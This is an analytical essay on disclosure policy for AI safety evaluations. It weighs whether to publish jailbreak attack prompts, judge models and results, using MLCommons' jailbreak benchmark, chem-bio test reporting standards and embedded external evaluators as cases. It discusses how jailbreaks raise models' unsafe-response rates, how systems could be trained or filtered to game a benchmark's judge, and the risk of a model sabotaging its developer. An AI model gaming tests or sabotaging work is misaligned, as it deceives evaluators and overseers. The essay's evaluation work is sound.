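Publishing attack prompts saves attackers the same three days of computing that it saves defenders. Public prompts can also end up in training data, which may raise a model's test score more than it improves the model's safety. And a fixed set of prompts becomes less useful as companies patch their models against it.

One reply is that the known attacks are already public, so withholding them mainly inconveniences researchers. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) reports an automated system that rebuilt 30 attacks from their papers in an average of 28 minutes each, so withholding the code may conceal little. But this reply doesn't cover new attacks, which aren't public until someone publishes them, and JailbreakBench requests state-of-the-art attacks. Attacks that are already public can also still be harmful. The jailbreak in CAISI's test was common knowledge, yet it worked on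 DeepSeek's model 94% of the time. Warning companies early helps with models they host, but nobody can patch the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

The other reply is that secrecy protects weak tests from criticism. AgentDojo's bugs and the flaws in HarmBench's judge were found because outsiders could examine the tests, and a private test with the same faults could have kept them for years. This is hard to prove because outsiders can't count the errors in private tests, but it would be surprising if those tests had fewer.

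This argument supports publishing the rest of the test more strongly than it supports publishing the attack prompts. CAISI needed AgentDojo's scenarios and code, Chao and colleagues needed HarmBench's judge, and Cisco needed HarmBench's base requests. Among the main cases here, only CAISI's jailbreak test of DeepSeek relied on published attack prompts. Most of these checks would still have been possible if evaluators had withheld only those prompts. Also withholding the code and the names of the specific attacks, as MLCommons does, would have ruled out a comparison like the one by Nguyen and colleagues.

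## The case for publishing the method and withholding the attacks

Evaluators who withhold their attack prompts, code and attack names have to give readers some other reason to believe the results. For its jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons publishes how it chose the systems, requests and attacks, how it judged the responses and how often the judge was wrong. Only authorised reviewers can see the attacks.

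MLCommons supports this policy because published attacks may help people misuse models, and because developers may train their models on them. The training problem arises even when an attack is too well known to help a criminal. If the test always uses a retired inspector and the detective chatbot's publisher learns this, the publisher can train the chatbot to refuse retired inspectors. The score will improve even though the chatbot may still name the murderer to a retired judge.

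MLCommons first dealt with this problem in AILuminate, its general safety benchmark. According to *AILuminate* (2025), the paper that introduced version 1.0, MLCommons drew 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 official ones at random from the same pool. Developers can use the practice prompts to find faults, while MLCommons grades systems on the official ones, which it keeps confidential. Since the two sets differ only by chance, a system that does much better on the practice prompts has probably learned those prompts without becoming safer in general. MLCommons also holds prompts in reserve, which it can swap into the official set to look for the same gap in scores. It openly publishes only a tenth of the practice set and supplies the rest on request.

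MLCommons keeps the judge's component models secret too. A developer with a copy of the judge could use it to block every answer it would flag before the answer reached the user. The system would then get a perfect score while still giving all the harmful answers that the judge misses.

### From anonymous systems to named ones

MLCommons released a draft of its jailbreak benchmark, version 0.5, in October 2025. For the benchmark, Goel and colleagues applied attacks to 1,200 openly available AILuminate prompts and tested 39 open-weight text models. They did not publish the attacks or name the papers they took them from, but they described the attacks privately to the systems' owners. MLCommons said it withheld the attack strings "to avoid enabling malicious use".

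MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports that the share of safe responses fell from 79.89% to 60.07% under attack. All 39 models did worse, and 35 dropped by at least one of the benchmark's five grades. But the results page lists the models only as "De-Identified System 1" to "De-Identified System 39", so a company choosing a chatbot could not learn from it which ones to avoid.

Anonymous results are also easy to misread. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), apparently drawing on version 0.5, reports that safety "dropped across all models tested" under attack. The report's preceding sentence says that "several frontier models" got good ratings in ordinary tests, so readers may conclude that the attacks made those models less safe. Version 0.5 tested only open-weight models, and the public can't look up which ones.

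Goel and colleagues compared their policy to coordinated disclosure in cybersecurity. Someone who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, typically allows 30 to 90 days for a fix, and may then publish. They point out that the deadline pushes companies to act. MLCommons tells the model owners but sets no date for publishing the attacks. It has some reason not to set one, because a software flaw loses most of its value to attackers once everyone has installed the fix, whereas an evaluator may want to use the same attack on next year's models.

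MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* promised a full version in early 2026 with public leaderboards, a more accurate judge and a better disclosure framework. Version 1.0 came out in October 2026. It names all eight systems and explains its disclosure rules at length. Its judge missed 16.4% of harmful responses, compared with 17.1% in version 0.5, and flagged 37.9% of safe responses, compared with 29.7%. MLCommons measured these rates on different sets of responses, so they don't establish whether the judge got better or worse.

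### What stays secret, and why

Maple and colleagues divide the material in version 1.0 as follows.

| Material | Public | Authorised reviewers only | Main reason for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Categories, number of attacks and how MLCommons chose them | Names, settings, code, finished prompts and which attack went with which request | Misuse and training on the test |
| Judge | Stages, scoring rules and error rates | Component models, their instructions, thresholds and the rule for combining them | Tuning systems to please the judge |
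| Results | Overall grade and Resilience Gap for each system; averages over all systems by hazard and attack category | Each system's results by hazard and attack category | No adequate margins of error |

Authorised reviewers can also see every prompt and response, the human labels and the scoring records.

MLCommons treats each release as irreversible, since it can't recall a file that people have copied. It therefore considers the worst harm that could realistically follow from a release, not the harm it expects on average. For each hazard it asks how severe and widespread the harm could be, whether anyone could undo it, whether the content has a lawful use, how skilled the likely attackers are, and whether they lack information or lack materials. More information adds little danger if attackers already know how to do something but can't get the equipment.

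Indiscriminate weapons, such as biological ones, could cause a catastrophe, and a lack of specialised knowledge is a large part of what stops attackers. Maple and colleagues therefore intend to publish only average results for these weapons. They gave child sexual exploitation equal scrutiny because the content has no lawful purpose. But child-safety experts advised them that results for each system would help organisations that respond to such abuse, so MLCommons expects to publish those in future.

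The child-safety decision is sensible, but it does not follow from the worst-case rule, which does not take benefits into account. The rule also does not address how much a release would add to what attackers already have. This matters because MLCommons takes all its attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions.

The withheld attack list would still be of some use to an attacker. The team tried each attack's documented settings on about 15 requests and three models, then kept the settings that worked best. It could not always reproduce the success rates in the original papers. A criminal with the list would therefore save time working out which published attacks still work and how to set them up, though the list would help far less than a new attack. For most of the benchmark's hazards, the risk that developers will train on the test is the better reason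 for secrecy.

### Why there are no results by hazard for each system

Version 1.0 does not report how often a particular model gives harmful answers about self-harm, which a parent might want to know. A member organisation suggested publishing such sensitive results only with margins of error. Maple and colleagues adopted this condition for every hazard but concluded that they could not yet meet it.

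One obstacle is the small number of requests. Without an attack, each system gives only 24 responses per hazard, so one verdict changes the failure rate by more than four percentage points. Suppose two systems would each give harmful answers to 10% of all such requests. With 24 requests, each has about a one-in-twelve chance of showing no failures and about the same chance of showing at least five, a failure rate of 21% or more. Luck alone could therefore make one system look perfect and the other dangerous. The attacks produce more responses, but only by rewriting the same 24 requests.

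The other obstacle is that the judge returns only "violating" or "non-violating", with no measure of confidence. MLCommons could calculate a margin of error for the choice of requests, but not one that included the judge's mistakes. A narrow margin that left out those mistakes would make the results look more reliable than they are.

This is a good reason to withhold the detailed results, but it also applies to some of the published ones. The table of averages by hazard has no margins of error either, and the same judge produced it.

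### What version 1.0 found

Maple and colleagues chose the models by ranking those on one hosting service by monthly downloads and taking at most one per company in each of two size classes. They aimed for ten models and ended up with eight after the hosting service changed what it offered.

To choose the requests, they ran the practice prompts on twelve systems and kept those that drew an unsafe answer from at least two. They then favoured requests that most of the systems handled safely, and two people picked the final 24 for each hazard. This excludes requests that every model refuses without an attack, even if an attack would work on them, so the measured effect of the attacks may be smaller than it would be for a random set of requests.

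Overall, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% under attack, a Resilience Gap of 7.57 percentage points. The counts in the second column below are calculated from the published percentages and the 192 responses to plain requests for each hazard (24 from each of eight systems).

| Hazard | Unsafe without an attack | Unsafe under attack | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
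| Violent crime | 1.56% (3 responses) | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% (7) | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Non-violent crime | 8.85% (17) | 20.45% | 11.59 |
| Sex-related crime | 7.29% (14) | 16.87% | 9.58 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% (10) | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% (27) | 22.66% | 8.60 |
| Defamation | 11.46% (22) | 19.74% | 8.29 |
| Hate | 17.71% (34) | 21.79% | 4.08 |
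| Privacy | 17.71% (34) | 20.60% | 2.89 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% (27) | 16.05% | 1.99 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% (39) | 17.67% | −2.64 |

The largest gaps are for hazards where models rarely fail without an attack. Maple and colleagues suggest that this is because attacks have more refusals to overcome there. The gap doesn't measure overall safety, since a system that falls from 99% safe to 89% under attack has the same gap as one that falls from 60% to 50%.

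The overall figure also combines very different results for small and large models. The three small models had an average gap of about 21 points. If the overall figure weights each model equally, the five large ones must average slightly below zero. Three of the large models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without one.

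Negative gaps have several possible causes. A model may recognise the attack and refuse, which is a real defence. It may also fail to understand the disguised request, or it may give a harmful answer in a form the judge can't decode. The published results do not separate these cases.

Because MLCommons published its selection rules, readers can spot an apparent inconsistency in the size classes. The rules count models with up to 31 billion parameters as small, but Gemma 4 31B is listed as large. Its exact size may be just over the limit. If it belongs with the small models, their average gap falls from about 21 points to below 16.

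Almost everything about the test changed between version 0.5 and version 1.0, so the fall in the overall gap from 19.8 to 7.57 points is not evidence that models have become safer.

| | Version 0.5 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 39, anonymous | 8, named |
| Base requests | 1,200 | 264 |
| Hazards | 12 | 11 |
| Judge | One model with special instructions | Several models working in stages |
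| Unsafe without an attack | 20.11% | 11.08% |
| Unsafe under attack | 39.93% | 18.65% |

The attacks also changed. Goel and colleagues gave every attack equal weight. They found that the strongest had a large effect and the weakest almost none, so changing the mix could shift the score by itself. The choice of models probably matters too, because the small models in version 1.0 had roughly the same gap as the whole group in version 0.5. Working out how much of the fall came from each change would require running some of the same models, requests and attacks under both versions.

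### The judge's error rates do not fit the results

The overall unsafe rate of 18.65% already shows that the judge cannot have flagged 37.9% of safe responses throughout the run. Outsiders can also work out how much its real false-flag rate matters. Let h be the true share of harmful responses under attack, and f the share of safe responses that the judge wrongly flagged. If it caught 83.6% of the harmful ones, as it did among the labelled responses that MLCommons used to calibrate it, then:

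measured rate = 0.836h + f(1 − h)

The same measured rate of 18.65% could therefore mean any of the following.

| Safe responses wrongly flagged | True share of harmful responses under attack |
|---|---|
| 0% | 22.3% |
| 5% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 11.8% |
| 15% | 5.3% |
| 18.65% | 0% |

A possible innocent explanation is that the labelled responses included few plain refusals, which are easy to judge. If 70% of the safe responses in the full run were refusals, which the judge always passed, and it wrongly flagged 37.9% of the rest, it would have flagged about 11% of all safe responses. The true share of harmful responses would then be about 10%, little more than half the published figure.

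The judge may also make more mistakes under attack, which would distort the Resilience Gap. Suppose 5% of responses were harmful both with and without an attack. If the judge wrongly flagged 7.3% of safe responses to plain requests and 15.2% of safe responses to attacks, the measured unsafe rates would be about 11.1% and 18.6%. These nearly match the published figures, although the attacks in this example had no effect. Judge errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap, since many other tests have found that jailbreaks work, but the published data don't show how much of it they explain. Judge errors could also help explain why the rates under attack are so similar across hazards.

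The error rates in version 0.5 fail a similar check. Its judge flagged 29.7% of safe responses in calibration, yet it counted only 20.11% of responses to plain requests as unsafe. The likely reason is simpler here. Goel and colleagues calibrated the judge on attack prompts, and responses to plain requests are easier to judge. The error rates are at least possible for responses to attacks, where applying them to the measured 39.93% gives a true unsafe rate of about 19%.

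Maple and colleagues accept that the unsafe rates are imprecise but argue that grades are more reliable. A grade depends on a system's unsafe rate divided by a reference system's, and they expect the division to cancel some of the error that affects both. But the judge's errors can also make systems look more alike. Suppose a system gives harmful answers 10% of the time and the reference system 5%. The ratio is 2, for a grade of "Fair". If the judge also flags 10% of each system's safe responses and misses 16.4% of the harmful ones, the measured rates become 17.4% and 13.7%. The ratio falls to 1.3, and the grade rises to "Good".

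### What withheld data would settle

MLCommons could resolve much of this without publishing any attack prompts. Its 859 labelled responses come from 15 base requests, 10 attacks and 12 systems. It could publish how many responses people labelled harmful, how many were refusals, and how often the judge erred for each system and attack category. Readers could then see whether the labelled responses were unusually difficult or whether a few systems caused most of the errors.

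Those counts would not replace a check on the full run. Two of the benchmark's attacks were added too late to appear among the labelled responses. MLCommons also used the labelled set to choose the judge, so the error rates may be lower than they would be on new responses from the same sources. The nine reviewers agreed well on the final verdict for the first 40 responses, but less on the two scales it was based on. Their reliability was 0.54 on whether a response treated the harmful act as acceptable and 0.63 on whether it gave usable help.

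A better check would take two random samples from the full run, one of responses to plain requests and one of responses to attacks. Several people would label each response without seeing the judge's verdict. MLCommons would then publish, for each sample, how many harmful responses the judge caught and missed, and how many safe responses it passed and flagged. With 400 safe responses in a sample, the estimate of how often the judge flags safe responses would be accurate to within about four percentage points. Authorised reviewers could do this now, because MLCommons has kept all the responses.

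For the next version of the test, MLCommons plans to use a new judge, collect a larger set of labels and resolve reviewers' disagreements over them. It also plans to draw the base requests from AILuminate's confidential official set. These changes should improve the test, but they won't show how many version 1.0 verdicts were wrong unless someone labels responses from that run.

### What secrecy costs

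Keeping the attack prompts secret limits which systems MLCommons can test. To test a company's hosted model, MLCommons would have to send the prompts to the company, which might keep them. Maple and colleagues left out closed models partly for this reason and partly because the companies' terms may forbid testing. The benchmark therefore doesn't cover the closed versions of Claude, GPT or Gemini that many people use. MLCommons plans to add closed systems later, and will then need some assurance that their owners won't store the prompts or train on them.

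Withholding the attacks also keeps outsiders from finding some errors. Maple and colleagues had a rule against testing any model that had helped create the attacks, since attacks tuned on a model may work unusually well against it. After running the benchmark, they discovered that one attack had used Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the eight models under test, to write its prompts. They kept the attack and the model in the results, disclosed the overlap and calculated its largest possible effect. Removing the attack could lower a 40% failure rate by at most six points, and they say it would not change Qwen's grade. Readers could not have found the overlap without the list of attacks, so they had to rely on Maple and colleagues to report it honestly.

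Controlled access should catch such errors, but so far there is little evidence of how well it works. Maple and colleagues report only the member organisation's review of the attack code, and they do not name the member or say what it found. They also set out no criteria for becoming an authorised reviewer. Reviewers' independence matters because companies that build models also take part in the benchmark. For example, one of its authors works at Google DeepMind, and Google made two of the eight models. A published report from a reviewer with no stake in the results would give outsiders more reason to trust them.

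Other evaluators keep their prompts private while publishing more detailed results. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* withholds its test items "so they stay out of training data", but names the models in its results for attacks that seek help with chemical and biological weapons. A single chemical weapons attempt had a 5.7% chance of succeeding against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI also names the models whose safeguards it broke.

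MLCommons' refusal to publish such figures is easier to defend for open-weight models, because nobody can patch the copies people have already downloaded. Google and OpenAI can still strengthen the safeguards on their hosted models, and a poor public result gives them a reason to do so.

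## The case for restricted access to the most dangerous tests

For tests involving biological and chemical weapons, some evaluators would withhold far more than the attack prompts. They argue that the questions, detailed scores and analysis of a model's failures could each help someone cause mass casualties, so only a few vetted reviewers should examine them on the public's behalf.

Many tests in this area are dangerous capability evaluations, which measure what a model knows or can do rather than whether it can be jailbroken. Developers may switch off the model's safeguards for these tests, because an attacker might get past them. The results can be sensitive in a way that a refusal rate is not. Suppose the tester of the detective chatbot reported that it correctly names the murderer in novels from the 1930s but invents one for later books. Readers would then know which of its answers to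 believe, even though the report named no murderer. Similarly, a breakdown of how well a model handles each step of making a weapon would show a criminal which of its answers to trust, and an analysis of its mistakes would show where to look for help elsewhere.

### What evaluators leave out

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, maintains one of the best-known tests of this kind, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks models to solve problems in laboratory procedures. SecureBio shares the questions directly with AI developers and other evaluators instead of putting them online, and those groups can then publish scores. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, gives results for the 107 of 279 questions in the July 2026 release that need no images.

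VCT leaves out explicitly hazardous material and covers methods that could serve either legitimate research or weapons work, so one leaked question would do little harm. The full set with its answers would be more useful to a criminal because it collects practical know-how in one place. Developers could also train models on it. The argument for secrecy is stronger for the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, another test in the Beam report, because biosecurity experts chose its pathogens for their potential use in weapons.

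Governments have been at least as guarded. In May 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute reported that models roughly matched people with PhD-level training on more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions. It identified the models only by colour names, so readers could not tell which products had performed this well.

Companies give two reasons for withholding safety information. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. Only the first reason supports restricting access to protect the public, and readers often cannot tell which reason explains a gap in a report.

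### How readers can check a report without the questions

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer should report about a chemical or biological test so that outsiders can judge it. Its examples of hazardous information are details of how to acquire chemical or biological weapons, how to complete critical parts of an attack, and little-known facts about particular pathogens. The standard calls for developers to publish overall scores, which are not among these examples.

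STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. Some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders.

| Group | Criteria | What the developer should state | What a reader can then check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The capability tested and the kind of attacker it would help; the scores that would indicate danger or its absence; an example question and answer | Whether the test fits the threat |
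| Construction and grading | 9 | The number and format of the questions; who wrote the answer key; who or what graded the answers, and how reliably | Whether the score is precise and comparable with others |
| Elicitation | 3 | The model version, the safeguards in place and the techniques used to get good answers | Whether a low score could reflect a half-hearted attempt |
| Performance | 3 | Typical or best scores, the margin of error, the number of runs and results under other conditions | Whether a difference could be luck |
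| Baseline | 5 | Which people took the test, how they scored and under what conditions, or why there was no human comparison | What the score means |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion and its evidence; what would overturn it; a forecast; the time allowed for review before release; any disagreements | Whether the conclusion follows |

Most criteria have a minimum, worth half a point, and a stricter version worth a full point. For the danger scores, the minimum is to say whether the test could give strong evidence either way. Full credit requires stating the thresholds and whether the developer set them before running the test. In one invented example, a score below 60% counts as strong evidence that a model lacks expert laboratory skills, while 60% or more calls for further tests. A developer who announces such a threshold in advance cannot quietly raise it when the model does better than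 expected.

Even the number of questions helps readers judge how precise a score is. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. If those questions are a random sample of the ones Anthropic might have asked, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way. With the 107 questions in the Beam report, the margin is between 9 and 10 points.

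A test's answer format can change the conclusion readers draw from its scores. OpenAI reported that its o3 model and its older o1 both scored 59% on an early version of VCT when they had to pick one right answer. Under SecureBio's recommended format, in which models must pick every right answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the newer model looked better at virology only in the second format. To understand this difference, readers need to know the format but not the questions.

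The criterion that asks for an example question is the most likely to create a hazard. McCaslin and colleagues let developers black out major parts of the question, as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. Their own sample hides the pathogen, the genes and the whole procedure, but a reader can tell that the test demands a long, detailed plan rather than a single fact. Anthropic's description of its 33 questions did not make clear which of these they required.

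If a redacted version would still reveal too much, the developer can leave a detail out and show it to an independent party, such as a government AI institute. The developer loses no points for the omission if it discloses this in the report and includes a statement from that party. This resembles MLCommons' use of authorised reviewers, except that readers are promised a public statement. Such a statement is more useful if the reviewer specifies what they saw. For example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, disclosed in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had read five passages missing from the public version of an Anthropic report. It also tried to mark every conclusion that drew on non-public evidence.

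STREAM measures only the quality of the reporting. A badly designed test can score full marks if the developer describes it fully, since readers can then see the flaws. That reasoning fails where a reviewer's statement replaces the detail, because readers then depend on the reviewer to notice and mention the flaws.

### How well company reports meet the standard

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to reports from spring 2025 on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers scored each criterion separately, and all three then settled disagreements together. They also invited the companies to object to the scores.

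Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, and 8 were met fully. Individual tests did much worse. One test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, and another met 8 of 22. The best-documented test in the Claude report met 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

No report met any of the other seven criteria, even partly. None gave an example question, full details of how testers got the best performance from the model, or concrete conditions under which the company would abandon its conclusion. The companies may have withheld the questions for safety, and their techniques for security or commercial reasons. But they could have stated those conditions without revealing anything about weapons, so the need for secrecy cannot explain why all three left them out.

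The Gemini report also lacked human scores, so readers could see only that Gemini did better than its predecessors. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison favors Gemini on VCT, however, because, as Reed and colleagues point out, the experts took the version that asks for every right answer and Gemini took the easier one.

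The three companies published these reports before the standard existed, so the low scores do not show that they ignored it. They were also among the most open developers at the time. Others had published no report on their main models or had said too little about these tests for a comparison.

### Outside reviewers inside the companies

Outside testing of unreleased models is an established practice. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, these included tests of the model's ability to plan laboratory work. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went further and agreed to let evaluators work inside their companies.

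The published agreements mostly concern how models behave in training and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, but METR's first results under the new access do not concern weapons. They are still useful evidence on whether a vetted reviewer can stand in for the public, because they show who controls what the reviewer may say.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it was giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and internal tools, and Anthropic can require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

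A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. OpenAI can ask them to redact confidential information and to delay publication. Transluce and Apollo Research have published the most detail about their terms.

| Reviewer | Access | What the company controls | What the reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like, for six staff | Redaction of non-public information | Disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether findings depended on them |
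| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | Approval of staff, requests for redactions and a ban on results about internal-only models | Write its own report and say whether the restrictions affected its conclusions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months for six staff, within agreed limits | Requests for redactions and confirmation of what employees say | Explain how redactions and refused confirmations limit its conclusions |

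Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that disputes go first to its contact at OpenAI, and it can then take them to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also get the complete findings, including those about models OpenAI has not released. But the ban on publishing results about internal-only models works as a veto over part of the assessment, because Transluce could not tell the public about a serious problem it found in one of them.

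An unusual rule in Apollo Research's terms bars it from publishing what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or the firm can establish it independently (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quoting Apollo Research). OpenAI may also ask the firm to remove evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses the firm's right to explain the limits on its work publicly.

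### What happened when the evidence was redacted

METR has already used its right to describe redactions. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR said it was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Redactions mattered much less in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said in that report that, apart from the exceptions it noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

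The redactions led to a dispute with the British Parliament. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report on 27 November. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December, saying the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". In a letter the same day, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that reasons for not publishing information don't justify withholding it from a committee of Parliament.

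Byrne's argument is good because restricted access is supposed to let someone outside the company see what the public can't. If the company can also choose which outsiders qualify, it can turn away any it finds inconvenient. Anthropic could reply that every extra reader makes a leak more likely, but it has already trusted six people from METR.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, as enacted in September 2025, requires the largest developers of advanced models to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment when they release a new model. These risks include expert-level help with chemical and biological weapons. Developers must also publish the results and say how much outside evaluators were involved, although the law does not require them to use any.

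Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the full text for five years. This record matters for the most dangerous tests because an investigator can later use it to check whether a "public safety" redaction really concerned public safety.

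Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, the regulator sees more than the public does. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model, with at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random samples are harder to manipulate than examples the company picks. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce large-scale risks. Companies can remove anything from the summary that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The code also requires independent outside evaluators, except for models that are no riskier than one already assessed and for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator.

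Neither SB 53 nor the code requires anyone to publish test questions. Both allow redactions for commercial secrecy, so companies can withhold information even when it isn't dangerous.

### Reviewers whom the company chooses

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too little independence, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated people at an audited company would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company, but this condition does not cover friendships.

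The companies' recent conduct supports the complaint about revocable access. In September, Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes no such terms in the pilot and reports that many safety researchers think the pilot falls far short. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but says the same of the programme as a whole, and thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

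Some of the criticism comes from within METR. Cotra (2026), who works there, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. If they publish only a verdict, outsiders cannot tell a careful investigation from a lenient one, and companies can get away with choosing friendly evaluators. Cotra admits that full openness is not always practical. METR's report on a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face explained its methods but left out its prompts and code.

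Supporters of embedded review reply that public scrutiny would miss some of the worst risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model cannot catch dangers that arise earlier, while the company is training the model or using it internally. This argument is persuasive for the risk that a model might sabotage its developer's work, but less persuasive for biology tests, which outsiders could run on a released model if they had the questions.

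Another reply is that reviewers chosen by a company do sometimes contradict it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In the public version of its report, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The public learned how close the company was to its own threshold only because an outsider had read both versions and was allowed to say so.

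That episode shows that at least one chosen reviewer, METR, will do more than flatter the company. But the company can still end the arrangement. For biological and chemical tests, a government institute with a legal right of access would be a better reviewer than one that needs an invitation, because it could hold dangerous material securely and a company could not turn it away.

Access alone does not make a result reproducible. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, according to EconoTimes. A test can be repeatable without being public. SecureBio already shares VCT with several organisations, so one of them could repeat another's test with the same questions, model and settings, and publish only whether the scores matched.

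## Does a re-run give the same result? Temperature and random seeds

Random word choice can give two organisations different scores when they put the same questions to the same model. The size of the difference depends on the temperature and on how strongly the model favours one kind of answer to each request.

Take two requests to the detective chatbot, and treat each response as a single choice between refusing and complying. On the first request, refusal leads compliance by 2 in the scores that enter the temperature formula. With only two options, the formula reduces to:

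chance of compliance = 1 / (1 + exp(2 / T))

On the second request, compliance leads by 2, so the chances are the other way round.

| | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request: chance of compliance | 11.9% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Second request: chance of compliance | 88.1% | 98.2% | 100% |
| Average of the two | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that five runs of one request disagree | 47% | 9% | 0% |

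At T = 1, nearly half of such requests would get mixed verdicts over five runs, and at T = 0 none would. A tester who looked only at the average would miss this and conclude that temperature made no difference. As the temperature falls, the rates for single requests spread towards 0% and 100% while the average stays the same, a pattern that Chouldechova and colleagues also describe.

The average stays flat here only because one request is as likely to be refused as the other is to be answered. If nine requests in ten were like the one the model usually refuses, the average would fall from 19.5% at T = 1 to 11.4% at T = 0.5 and 10% at T = 0. Models refuse most plain harmful requests, so a tester can't assume the average will stay the same when the temperature changes.

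### How often verdicts change between runs

Larsen measured this kind of instability in a study first published in December 2025 and revised in October 2026. The study gave 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, with no attacks added, to four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 responses. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. A request "flipped" if its responses did not all get the same label.

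| Requests that flipped | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | All 20 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Mean | 7.8% | 13.9% | 16.8% | 19.4% | 24.9% |

The largest change is between temperatures 0 and 0.3, so even a low temperature reduces stability considerably. The last column is higher partly because a set of 20 responses is more likely to contain a disagreement than a set of five. At T = 1, the first request in the worked example would flip in 47% of five-run tests but in 92% of twenty-run tests. A flip rate therefore means little without the number of runs.

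Higher temperatures made responses less stable but not more harmful. Full compliance was least common at T = 1, at 3.0% of responses, and Larsen suggests that the models may simply have become less coherent.

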